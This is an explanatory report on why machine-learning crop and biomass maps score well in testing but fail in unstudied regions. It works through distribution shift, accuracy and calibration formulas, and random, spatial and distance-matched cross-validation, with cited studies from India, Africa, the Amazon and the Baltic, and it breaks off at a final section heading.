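# Evaluation gaps when AI is used in settings its developers never studied: the record of agronomy and remote sensing

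## What a model evaluation covers and what it leaves out

An evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model does on cases whose right answers are already known. People then use the model on other cases. Its deployment setting is the places, seasons, people and conditions in which they use it, and the coverage gap is the part of that setting that the test data don't represent. Any AI system can have a coverage gap, because developers test on the data they have and release to people they may never have studied. Farming and satellite mapping are useful for studying the problem because crops, fields and planting dates differ between regions, and surveyors can visit a field to check what grows there.

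*Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) trained crop classifiers on five US counties, three of them in the Midwest, and ran them on plots in northern India. The American units were patches of adjoining land under one crop, which may include several fields, and their average size ranged from 76 to 260 hectares depending on the county. The median Indian plot was 0.148 hectares. The American data ran from the end of March to late October, while the Indian crops grew in the rabi, the winter season from roughly October to March.

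Within the US, classifiers using inputs from AlphaEarth reached an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1, formula below) of 0.94 for maize and 0.89 for wheat. AlphaEarth is a geospatial foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain on satellite data and then adapt to many mapping tasks. On the Indian plots, classifiers using AlphaEarth inputs averaged 0.326 across maize, rice and wheat. Those using an older kind of input, the coefficients of a smooth wave fitted to each field's seasonal signal, averaged 0.493. The 0.94 and the 0.326 aren't directly comparable because the first is for one crop and the second is an average of three, but Goyal and colleagues put the drop from the US to India at about 0.50 for the AlphaEarth inputs and 0.27 for the wave coefficients. The Indian dataset gives each plot only one crop label, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers would do where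 a farmer grows two crops together.

### From images to a map

The images often come from Sentinel-2, a pair of European Space Agency satellites. According to *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (Tong and Wang, 2025), the pair revisits any spot every five days and records light in 13 bands, from visible to shortwave infrared, at 10 to 60 metres per pixel. The mapmaker discards the cloudy observations and arranges the rest by date, which gives each pixel a time series. A season of images separates crops better than a single date because crops differ in their phenology, the timing of growth stages such as greening up, peaking and ripening.

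The usual summary of greenness is the normalized difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (NIR − Red) / (NIR + Red)

NIR stands for near-infrared reflectance. Leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb red light, so a leafy pixel that reflects 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red scores 0.80. Bare soil that reflects 25% of the near-infrared and 20% of the red scores 0.11.

Clouds leave gaps on different dates in different places, so many mapmakers resample each series to evenly spaced dates. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of preparing the series and eleven classifiers in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*. Seven-day steps with a Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, worked best, though random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) stayed competitive when the new area resembled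 the one used for training. With any of these classifiers, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels of pixels whose crops are known. The mapmaker then runs the model on every pixel in the area being mapped (the prediction domain), including those nobody visited.

### Where the labels come from

Reference data are the labels an evaluator treats as true when scoring a model. In Belgium, France and the Netherlands, they come from farmers, who declare what they grow on each parcel. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture combines surveys with a classifier to make the Cropland Data Layer, which Tong and Wang list as 85–95% accurate for major crops. A high score against this layer therefore shows that a model agrees with another model's map, which contains errors. Goyal and colleagues used the layer for their US labels and kept only patches above a minimum size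 with consistent labels over at least six years, which probably excluded many of the harder cases.

Both methods need a government with money and a reason to collect the data. Chang, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping*, attribute the patchy crop maps outside the US and EU to weaker self-reporting policies, thinner government resources and the prevalence of smallholdings, which are harder to map. Even datasets meant to cover the whole world are heavily imbalanced. WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency, has 1.3 million points in 176 countries labelled as cropland or not cropland, and 40% of them are in the USA, Spain and Belgium (Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues, 2025, *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*). The 255,000 points that also name the crop are even less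 evenly spread. Tong and Wang built a dataset to study transfer between regions, but it covers eight countries, none of them African, and about 80% of its samples come from the USA and France.

Crop data has gaps in rich countries as well. *PLANTEUR* (2026), a crop-mapping benchmark for tropical regions, relies on French parcel declarations, which are mandatory only for farmers in the EU's Common Agricultural Policy. Many small farms never file one, and the benchmark leaves out coffee and vanilla because there were too few samples.

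*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers commonly train models in data-rich regions, often Western ones, and apply them in data-poor regions, often in the Global South.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. With x as the inputs (here the image series) and y as the truth (the crop), the standard terms classify shifts by which distributions of x and y change and which stay the same.

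**Covariate shift** changes how often each input occurs, p(x), but not how likely each label is for a given input, p(y|x). Suppose most maize in the training region is irrigated, while most maize in the new region is rain-fed and grows thinner. Thin maize was rare in the training data, but its curve indicates maize in both regions.

**Label shift** changes the class frequencies, p(y), but not what each class looks like, p(x|y). Wheat makes up 52% of the Indian plots above and rice 3%. In a district with those shares reversed, each wheat plot would look the same, but a classifier that favours wheat in doubtful cases would be wrong more often. Chang and colleagues found something similar when they mixed regions. A model trained on 900 South African images scored an average F1 of 0.70 in South Africa. Adding 4,000 images from other regions lowered the score to 0.45, and they attribute such losses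 to differences in class balance and field shape.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and truth. In *TimeMatch*, Nyborg, Pelletier and colleagues (2021) compared regions of Europe where the same crops follow similar growth curves on different dates. A model trained in one region can mistake another region's spring barley for winter barley. They point out that training the model to ignore dates works poorly as a solution, because timing may be the main difference between the two crops.

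A move from Nebraska to Uttar Pradesh presumably involves all of these at once.

Images of the new region cost much less than labels, so it matters what evaluators can learn from images alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, treat a change in the inputs as detectable, if difficult to detect, but prove that nobody can recover accuracy in the new region from unlabelled data without an assumption about the kind of shift. Under pure covariate shift, with no inputs outside the old range, evaluators can estimate it by weighting the errors from the training region by the ratio of input probabilities, p_new(x)/p_old(x). Under pure label shift, the weight is the ratio of label probabilities, p_new(y)/p_old(y). The two assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates for the same images.

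In an invented example, half the fields in the training region grow winter barley and half grow spring barley. Early green-up occurs in 90% of the winter barley and 30% of the spring barley. The model labels every early field as winter barley and every late one as spring barley, so it mislabels 20% of fields. In a new region, images show that 78% of fields green up early. If the shift is purely a covariate shift, the error rises to about 22%. If it is purely a label shift, winter barley must now cover 80% of the fields, and the error falls to 14%. If the relation between green-up and crop has changed, the error could be anything. The images would be identical in all three cases, so only local labels can show which one holds.

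Some inputs may also lie outside the range of the training data. For example, a January peak in greenness has no counterpart in a series that begins at the end of March. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined for such inputs, because the training region doesn't determine their labels. Their replacement compares each new input mainly with nearby old ones, but it still needs labels from both the training region and the new one.

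Unlabelled data can still give a rough warning that a model may be less accurate in a new region. Zhang and colleagues computed distances between regions from images, text or map coordinates, and larger distances tended to go with larger accuracy losses. The rank correlation for the best distance measure ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 across four tests, none of them a crop-mapping task.

### The scores and their formulas

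On a yes-or-no map of cropland, every test point is a true positive (TP, cropland that the map marks as cropland), a false positive (FP, other land that the map marks as cropland), a false negative (FN, cropland that the map misses) or a true negative (TN, other land that the map marks as other land). N is the total number of test points.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | Share of all points that are right |
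| Precision, or user's accuracy | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the mapped cropland that is real |
| Recall, or producer's accuracy | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the real cropland on the map |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | An average that stays low if either part is low |

Now take 1,000 points in a dry country, 20 of them cropland, and a model that never outputs "cropland".

| | Map: cropland | Map: other land |
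|---|---|---|
| **Truth: cropland** | 0 | 20 |
| **Truth: other land** | 0 | 980 |

Overall accuracy is 980/1,000, or 98%. Recall is 0/20. Precision is 0/0, which evaluators conventionally record as zero, and F1 is zero too.

*How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 maps with reference points in eight countries. In Mali, where about 2% of the points were cropland, the map from the software company Esri classed every point as non-crop and was 98% accurate, the highest accuracy of the 11. The Digital Earth Africa map was 96% accurate and found 89% of the cropland. Only 31% of the points it marked as cropland were correct, so its F1 score was 0.46.

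When there are several crops, evaluators often report macro F1, which averages the crops' F1 scores and gives each crop equal weight. Wheat, maize and rice make up 52%, 7.5% and 3.3% of the dataset from India. On plots in those proportions, a program that labeled every plot wheat would have an accuracy of 83% and a macro F1 of about 0.30, only slightly below the 0.326 from India.

Yield models output a quantity instead of a class, and their usual score is

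R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true yield of field i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true yields. A perfect model scores 1. Predicting the mean for every field scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Say three fields yield 2, 3 and 4 tonnes per hectare, and a model from a richer region predicts 5, 6 and 7. The model ranks the fields perfectly and its R² is 1 − 27/2 = −12.5. (Papers sometimes print "R²" for a plain correlation coefficient, as Kerner and colleagues do, and a negative value then means only that two things move in opposite directions.)

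Many models also attach a confidence to each output. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. To measure it, evaluators sort the predictions into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Group k contains nₖ predictions, with accuracy accₖ and average confidence confₖ. If a model makes one prediction for each of 100 plots, all with 90% confidence, and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30.

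### What a score is a score of

All of these formulas take a list of test points, but none has a term for where the points came from. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML*, distinguishes accuracy over the whole prediction domain, which a map's user wants to know, from the statistic computed on an evaluation sample. That statistic describes the model's performance on the sample, and its meaning elsewhere depends on how the sample relates to the prediction domain.

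In a probability sample, the evaluator draws test locations at random from the whole domain, with known chances of selection and independently of the training data. The model's score on that sample is then a valid estimate of its score across the domain, whatever the model and wherever its training labels came from. Rolf notes that such samples are far from standard. More often, researchers merge whatever data exist, then test either on random portions of them (random cross-validation) or on blocks of locations away from the training locations (spatial cross-validation).

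The choice of test data can change a model's score considerably. For WorldCereal, Butsko and colleagues fine-tuned the same foundation model to tell crop types apart and tested it in three ways. It scored a macro F1 of 0.81 on a random fifth of the data, 0.69 on the latest year when that year was withheld from training, and 0.65 on withheld countries. Each score is correct for its own sample, but the score on withheld countries is the most relevant to somebody who wants to map Morocco (Morocco alone scored 0.38).

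A model's precision changes with the share of land that is cropland, even if its error rates on each kind of land stay the same. Suppose a map finds 80% of cropland and wrongly marks 5% of other land as cropland. Its precision is 94% where half the land is cropland, but 25% where only 2% is, as among the Mali points.

### Catching a failure before harm

Governments and aid agencies follow food supplies through monitoring systems that use crop maps. Kerner and colleagues warn that a bad map can lead those systems to over- or underestimate crop conditions and the effects of a disaster. A validation method should therefore be judged by whether it stops a bad output before somebody acts on it. To do that, the test has to run before anyone relies on the output, it has to show the failure, and somebody has to change course as a result, for example by holding back a release, leaving a region off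 the map, collecting local labels or picking another model.

The conditions are deliberately strict. A careful test on American fields that finds no problems does not count as catching a failure in India. Kerner and colleagues exposed the empty Mali map, but the map was already public, so their check counts only if nobody had used it yet. Goyal and colleagues found the failure in a research exercise, and no map in use depended on it, so their test was in time. They recommend the older kinds of input for global work, but this meets the last condition only once a mapmaker follows the recommendation.

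## How the choice of test locations changes the measured accuracy

Most mapmakers can't afford to visit new fields just to score a map, so they hold back some of the labels they already have, usually through ten-fold cross-validation. The evaluator shuffles the labelled points into ten equal parts, called folds, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has served once as the test. This needs only computing time and happens before release, so it would be an ideal way to catch failures early if the results were reliable. Their reliability depends on where the labelled points lie, and ecologists and statisticians have argued for years about what to do when the points are close together.

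### Spatial autocorrelation

Two fields a kilometre apart usually share rainfall, soil and a planting date. Two fields 500 km apart may share none of these. This tendency of nearby places to resemble each other is spatial autocorrelation, and statisticians often measure it with a variogram:

γ(h) = ½ × the average of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs of points a distance h apart

Here z is the mapped quantity, such as yield. With autocorrelated data, γ is small at short distances, rises with h and often levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the autocorrelation range. Beyond that range, knowing the value at one point helps little in predicting the value at another.

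An invented example shows how this affects a score. Surveyors measure the yield of 50 fields in each of 20 villages. Village averages vary with a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare, and fields vary around their village's average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the total variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The model contains no information about how crops grow. It stores the average yield of each village in its training data, and for a field in any other village it outputs the overall average. Random ten-fold cross-validation then goes like this:

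1. The shuffle puts about 5 of each village's 50 fields into the test fold and leaves about 45 in the training data.
2. The model averages those 45 fields, which gives nearly the true village average.
3. Only the variation between fields in the same village remains as error, with a variance of about 0.256.
4. R² is 1 − 0.256/1.25, or about 0.80.

If the evaluator withholds whole villages instead, the model outputs the overall average for every test field and R² is about zero.

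Real models rarely receive village names, but rainfall, temperature and elevation, which change gradually across a landscape, can together come close to identifying a location. A flexible model can then learn a yield for each combination without learning any relationship that would hold elsewhere.

### Eleven million trees in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found this effect in forest maps. They began with two reference maps of carbon in tropical forests that both had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Other researchers had already used these maps to estimate greenhouse gas emissions.

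To find out how a poor map could get a good score, Ploton and colleagues built a map by the same general method, using tree inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries. The inventories covered 11.8 million trees on more than 190,000 plots. They converted the tree measurements to above-ground biomass, averaged the plots within 1-km pixels and kept 28,225 pixels after filtering. They then trained a random forest on 36 inputs. Nine came from MODIS, a NASA satellite sensor, and the other 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

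Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53 and a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. The variogram showed that biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km, so Ploton and colleagues next grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and withheld one whole cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose to 77.5. A model that outputs the training average for every pixel has an RMSE of 82, so the 36 inputs reduced the error by only about 5%. (Their R² is a squared correlation, which can't go below zero and ignores any constant bias, so the errors in tonnes are the safer comparison.)

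They also ran a buffered test, which holds out a single pixel and removes every training pixel within a chosen radius of it. R² was about 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 when the nearest training pixel was 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km.

Several other checks also suggest that the model was using location. A random forest given only map coordinates scored about the same as the full model at every radius. Ploton and colleagues also used the satellite and environmental inputs to predict a pixel's position, with an error of about 25 km. There is a physical reason to distrust the 0.53 as well, since MODIS data become uninformative above roughly 100 tonnes of biomass per hectare and these forests averaged 296. The usual diagnostic, checking a model's errors for spatial patterns, would have missed the problem because the errors from random cross-validation had no such pattern.

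Removing a pixel's neighbours from the training data may also remove the only examples with similar conditions, so the model would also have to extrapolate. Ploton and colleagues guarded against this in the buffered test by discarding any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. This check can't rule out new combinations of familiar values, but it makes extrapolation a less likely explanation for the fall to zero.

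The researchers could not prove that the same flaw had caused the two maps to conflict, because the mapmakers had not released their reference data. Their work checked the maps only indirectly, and after other researchers had relied on them.

Global maps show similar drops. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reports the results for two maps that Ludwig and colleagues re-scored in 2023. For the abundance of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms, R² fell from 0.46 with random cross-validation to 0.19 with spatial cross-validation. For specific leaf area (a leaf's area divided by its dry mass), it fell from 0.62 to 0.30.

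Ploton and colleagues had also looked at the nematode map, comparing its published R² of 0.86 with the 0.80 they got from coordinates alone. They describe the 0.86 as a cross-validation result, but it is so far above Ludwig's 0.46 that it is probably the final model's fit to its own training data. If so, the comparison is weak evidence, because a random forest fits its own training data well with almost any inputs. The drop from 0.46 to 0.19 is better evidence.

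Meyer (2022) pointed out in slides that global maps of soil, plant traits and nematodes are all based on clustered samples and extend far beyond them.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

A map's user usually wants to know its average accuracy over the whole area, part of which may be close to the training data. Suppose the region in the invented example has 40 villages and the surveyors visited 20. The model does well in the half they visited but has no basis for predictions in the other half, so its true R² over the whole map is just under 0.4. Random cross-validation greatly overestimates this at 0.80, while withholding whole villages underestimates it at about zero.

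Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, make this objection and propose a different remedy, which comes from classical sampling theory. They treat accuracy as a property of a fixed set of pixels. If the map has N pixels and eᵢ is the error at pixel i, then

MSE = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ², summed over all N pixels

The evaluator can't observe all N errors, so they draw a probability sample, in which pixel i has a known chance πᵢ of selection, and compute

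estimate = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ²/πᵢ, summed over the sampled pixels

Over many draws, pixel i appears in a share πᵢ of the samples and adds eᵢ²/πᵢ each time, so its average contribution is πᵢ × eᵢ²/πᵢ = eᵢ², its squared error. The estimate therefore equals the true mean squared error on average, and its square root estimates the RMSE.

This derivation assumes nothing about how errors at neighbouring pixels are related. A test point may lie right beside a training point, provided it was drawn at random with a known probability. Autocorrelation therefore doesn't invalidate the estimate, because the randomness comes from the evaluator's draw and not from the landscape. But the derivation requires every pixel's inclusion probability πᵢ to be above zero. If surveyors can't enter a district, its pixels never appear in the sum and the estimate describes only the rest of the map.

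The theory also gives the margin of error, which is about 4 percentage points for an accuracy of 80% measured at 400 test points chosen by simple random sampling, whether the map covers a district or a continent. In practice, it is difficult to reach 400 randomly chosen places.

Wadoux and colleagues compared the methods by simulation. They took an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area in the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth, so they could compute any model's real error. They drew 500 training pixels on a regular grid, at random, or in clusters, then trained a random forest on 28 inputs and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each layout.

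A separate random test sample of 500 pixels gave estimates centred on the true error. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random scatter, but it underestimated the error for the clusters. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three layouts, and the buffered version, with an exclusion radius of 350 km, overestimated it severely.

Wadoux and colleagues conclude that spatial cross-validation has "no theoretical underpinning" and that nobody should use it to assess map accuracy. They also see its aims as contradictory, because moving the test points far enough from the training points to make them independent forces the model to extrapolate, which evaluators want to avoid. Evaluators therefore have to choose the block size or buffer radius by judgement, and the score changes with their choice.

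The experiment supports Wadoux and colleagues' claim about bias, with some limits. The "truth" was a model's output, made partly from MODIS data. That is acceptable for comparing validation methods, as they argue, but it does not show how well satellites measure biomass. Their clusters were also spread over the whole study area by chance, so the experiment did not include a map with an entire region missing from the training data. They also accept that a probability sample isn't always possible. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer note that several later studies used the paper to justify random cross-validation. Any of those studies with clustered data would be relying on a method that Wadoux and colleagues found too optimistic.

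### Matching the distances

Ploton's results and Wadoux's objection are compatible. If accuracy falls with distance from the training data, a map's overall accuracy depends on how far its pixels are from that data, and an evaluator can compute those distances without new labels. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) based a method on this in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*. The method tests one point at a time and leaves out nearby training points until the distances from test points to their nearest training points have the same distribution as the distances from map pixels to theirs. In the region with 40 villages, about half the test fields would keep their neighbours in the training data and half would lose them, so the score would be close to the correct value of 0.4.

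That version trains a new model for every labelled point, which is too slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, wrote one that uses k folds:

1. Measure the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point, and from each map pixel (or a sample of them) to the nearest training point.
2. Test whether the first set of distances tends to be shorter than the second, which would mean that the training points are clustered. If there is no significant evidence of this, use random folds and stop.
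3. Otherwise, group the training points by location into q clusters. Try about 100 values of q, from k up to the number of training points. A small q gives large, well-separated clusters, and a large q comes close to testing single points.
4. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds.
5. For each candidate split, measure the distance from every test point to the nearest training point outside its own fold. Keep the split whose distances best match those of the map.

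The Wasserstein statistic measures the match in the last step:

W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr

G_cv(r) is the share of test points that have a training point within distance r, and G_map(r) is the same share for map pixels. W is in units of distance. When there are equal numbers of test points and map pixels, W can be calculated by sorting each group's distances to the nearest training point, pairing them in order, and averaging the absolute differences. If four map pixels lie 1, 10, 40 and 80 km from the nearest training point, a random split with test distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2 km has W = (0 + 9 + 38 + 78)/4, or about 31 km. A split with test distances of 2, 12, 35 and 70 km has W = 4.5 km, so the algorithm would select it over the random split.

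Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this on an artificial landscape covering the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in five layouts and 100 repeats of each. The estimates were reasonably close to the true error in every layout, while estimates from conventional spatial folds were too high in nearly all cases. Estimates tended to be worse when the match was poorer, and W, which measures the match, explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how far off they were, depending on the accuracy measure. With 4,000 clustered points, the version that holds out folds took 1.2 minutes, compared with 4.8 days for the version that holds out one point at a time.

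A second simulation, of biomass across Europe, went less well. When the training points were strongly clustered, the estimates were too optimistic, and W explained only 28% of the variation. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that over an area that large, differences in the inputs may matter as well as geographic distance.

The 2026 paper by Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer returns to the Amazon simulation and adds the case that Wadoux's version lacked. Its training points are scattered at random, absent from some areas, tightly clustered, or confined to one region while the map covers another. They use W here to measure how much extrapolation each layout requires, by comparing the distances between training points with the distances from map pixels to training points. W is small for the random scatter, rises with clustering and is largest when the map covers a different region from the training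 points. They conclude that interpolation and extrapolation are ends of a continuum, and that most real maps lie between them.

The results cover 100 runs of each layout. Random cross-validation suited the random layout. In the other layouts, its test points were much closer to the training data than the map's pixels were, and it tended to understate the error. With spatial blocks, the test points were much farther from the training data than the pixels were, except in the new-region layout. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the random, biased and clustered layouts. For the new region, even distance matching and spatial blocks understated the error.

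Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer use the term prediction-domain adaptive evaluation for both distance matching and methods that give harder test points more weight. *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (2026), a review, also recommends the approach. The approach's developers would always prefer a probability sample, and that preference seems right. The evidence cited here for distance matching comes from simulations that its developers ran, though the theory is plausible and the method reduces to ordinary random folds when the data are well spread.

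It also requires the evaluator to know the prediction domain in advance. If a ministry commissions a cropland map of one province and later runs the same model on the whole country, the original score does not apply to the national map. A developer who releases a model for anyone to use anywhere does not know which pixels the test locations should match.

### Choosing blocks and choosing models

Developers also use cross-validation to decide which model to release, so a misleading test can change the map as well as its score. Stock (2025) examined this in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation* for the Baltic Sea, where scientists use satellite measurements of the water's colour to map chlorophyll, the pigment in algae.

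Stock assembled 1,426 datasets of 200 to 1,500 points, at places and dates where research cruises had taken measurements. Synthetic chlorophyll values, known across the whole sea, replaced the measured ones, so Stock could calculate each model's true error over the area it was meant to map. Stock trained three models on every dataset: a linear formula using the ratio of blue to green light, a random forest using several wavelengths, and the same random forest with map coordinates added. The table gives the average errors as absolute percentage differences.

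| Model | True error | Random ten-fold | Best automatically generated blocks | Whole subbasins withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 40% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Random forest | 49% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| Random forest with coordinates | 54% | 24% | 31% | 37% |

Random cross-validation made the worst model, the random forest with coordinates, look like the best. It selected that model in over 99% of the datasets, although the linear formula had a lower true error than either random forest in at least 97% of them. Withholding whole subbasins of the sea gave the most accurate estimates in the table, but it still selected the model with coordinates in more than half the datasets, and in more than 80% when Stock measured error by RMSE.

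The choice was much easier without that model. Spatial cross-validation with large blocks chose correctly between the linear formula and the plain random forest in over 98% of datasets, compared with 86% for random folds (93% by RMSE). Large blocks can therefore prevent some bad choices before release, but they are less reliable when one of the candidate models can use location directly.

Block size mattered most among the options for generating blocks automatically. Stock tried sizes from 2 to 300 km, and blocks of more than 200 km usually gave the best results by the percentage measure. The blocks' shape, the number of folds and the way of assigning blocks to folds made little difference. Variograms of the inputs were still rising at 500 km and gave no usable block size, which lends some support to Wadoux's complaint about subjective choices. Correlograms, which plot correlation against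 distance, levelled off between 200 and 300 km and were a better guide.

Whether a split is too harsh can also depend on the error measure. For the linear formula, withholding subbasins gave an estimated percentage error of 38%, slightly below the true 40%, but an estimated RMSE of 0.20, above the true 0.18.

Stock uses block size and sampling to explain why earlier studies disagreed. One study that found little difference between random and spatial cross-validation had used 75-km blocks, which test extrapolation only over fairly short distances. Another covered 50 square kilometres, sampled evenly, so withheld points were no farther from the training data than the rest of the map was. Stock's own results come from one sea and a synthetic target, so the 200 km figure probably won't carry over to cropland, but the explanation doesn't depend on it.

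### Conditions missing from the whole dataset

In Stock's simulation, errors were especially high in the Bothnian Bay, the part of the Baltic with the fewest training data. An evaluator can only withhold points that somebody has collected, so an error measured in sampled areas may not apply to unsampled ones. If a condition is missing from the dataset, it is missing from every fold, and reweighting the test results cannot correct for this because there are no results for that condition. The same problem arises in a probability sample when part of the population has no chance of being selected.

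Choosing test locations to match the distances over which the model must predict doesn't solve this problem. When the map lies entirely outside the sampled region, the training points may be too close together for any split to reproduce those distances. Even a good match in kilometres, or in the values of the inputs, may miss a concept shift. For example, farmers in two otherwise similar districts may plant different varieties, with no input recording which.

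Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer advise mapmakers to restrict both the map and its accuracy estimate to the area of applicability, the region where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the estimate to hold. In their simulation, error estimates matched the true error more closely inside that area.

The same limit applies to the American fields that Goyal and colleagues used. No split of those fields, whether at random, in blocks, by county or by matched distances, could have tested a model on a small plot of wheat grown in India over the winter, so finding that failure required labels from India. A careful split might still have shown that a model was relying on location.

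## Experiments that withhold whole countries or regions

An evaluator who has labels from several countries can simulate using a model in a country that has none. In a leave-one-region-out test, they train the model on all regions but one, score it on the withheld region, and repeat this for each region. Withholding Kenya from a dataset of African countries may give a fair idea of how a model would do in Uganda, but probably a poor idea of how it would do in Nepal.

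Two papers suggest that such tests are uncommon, though neither made a systematic count. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) describes evaluation across countries as nearly absent from earlier work on predicting yields by satellite. In *Transfer Learning for Cross-Regional Crop Mapping*, Pandžić, Pavlović and colleagues (2026) looked through crop-mapping studies that moved a model between regions and found mostly American and Chinese study areas, with some in the EU and few elsewhere.

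### Maize yields in five African countries

Adjei compared three sets of inputs using 6,404 observations of maize yield from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania, covering 2017 to 2022. The "spectral" set had ten Sentinel-2 bands, four indices such as NDVI, and rainfall statistics. The other two sets were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces to summarize an image. One came from Prithvi-EO-1.0, a geospatial foundation model from IBM and NASA, and the other from ViT-Base, a vision model pretrained on ordinary photographs.

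Adjei trained three regressors on each set: ridge regression (a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients), a random forest, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Adjei scored all nine combinations with random five-fold cross-validation and again with one country withheld at a time.

| Inputs | Regressor | R², random folds | R², country withheld | Drop |
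|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Ridge | 0.191 | −0.093 | 0.284 |
| Spectral | Random forest | 0.289 | −0.073 | 0.362 |
| Spectral | XGBoost | 0.291 | −0.068 | 0.359 |
| Prithvi | Ridge | 0.180 | −0.027 | 0.207 |
| Prithvi | Random forest | 0.294 | −0.068 | 0.362 |
| Prithvi | XGBoost | 0.300 | −0.060 | 0.360 |
| ViT-Base | Ridge | 0.169 | −0.036 | 0.205 |
| ViT-Base | Random forest | 0.211 | −0.042 | 0.253 |
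| ViT-Base | XGBoost | 0.219 | −0.040 | 0.259 |

The drops in the last column were recalculated by subtraction. Adjei's text gives their range as 0.216 to 0.384, but both figures are arithmetic errors. Those two drops should be 0.207 and 0.284, and the correct range across all the drops is 0.205 to 0.362.

Every combination scores above zero under random folds and below zero when the country is withheld. The random-fold scores are not very good, though, and Adjei's summary of the data suggests a possible source for much of them.

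| Country | Observations | Mean yield (kg/ha) | Difference from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,396 | 3,278 | +509 |
| Malawi | 1,552 | 1,918 | −851 |
| Nigeria | 955 | 1,256 | −1,513 |
| Rwanda | 1,138 | 3,993 | +1,224 |
| Tanzania | 1,363 | 3,255 | +486 |

The average of the squared differences in the last column, weighted by each country's number of observations, is about 890,000. The total variance of the yields is 1,825², or about 3.33 million, so differences between country means account for about 27% of the variance. A program that predicted the country's mean yield for every field would therefore score an R² of about 0.27 under random folds.

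The best model scored 0.30. If it had captured all of the difference between countries, it would have explained only (0.30 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 4%, of the variation among fields in the same country. Nobody checked whether the models identified the country, but they could probably have done so from rainfall and landscape. Adjei misleadingly calls the random-fold scores "within-country", although each fold mixes all five countries. The paper reports no score for a model trained and tested in Kenya alone.

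The natural baseline for each withheld country is a program that predicts the mean yield of the other four. Adjei gives this program's error for each country, and pooling those errors gives an RMSE of about 1,950 kg/ha and an R² of about −0.14. The nine models had RMSEs of 1,850 to 1,908 kg/ha, so their inputs reduced the error by only 2% to 5%.

The R² values in the table also pool all five countries. When Adjei computed R² separately for each withheld country, the nine models' averages ranged from −0.47 to −0.63. R² varied too much between countries to rank the models, which would be hard to avoid with only five countries to withhold.

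Adjei attributes the failure mainly to label shift, since Rwanda's mean yield is more than three times Nigeria's, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Under label shift alone, a model with informative inputs could still predict four tonnes for a field that yields it. Adjei's inputs were weak because they reduced each growing season to a single median image, which removes the timing of growth, and covered the area out to 500 metres around each point, which would take in many smallholdings. When inputs contain little information about yield, a regression's predictions stay close to the training mean, and the gap between that mean and the new country's becomes error. Fertiliser, soil and seed varieties probably also change the yield that goes with a given image, which would be a concept shift. Adjei recommends adding data on all three.

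The test was also hard for Prithvi, whose developers designed it for sequences of images. Adjei gave it one image per season, without further training, and says the result shouldn't count against the model in general.

Nigeria's labels are coarser than those of the other four countries. Almost no Nigerian observations had GPS coordinates, so Adjei used official statistics for administrative units and placed each statistic at the centre of its unit, where the satellite image may show a town or a forest. Leaving Nigeria out didn't help. With the spectral inputs, R² over the other four countries was between −0.14 and −0.28.

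### Counties in the United States

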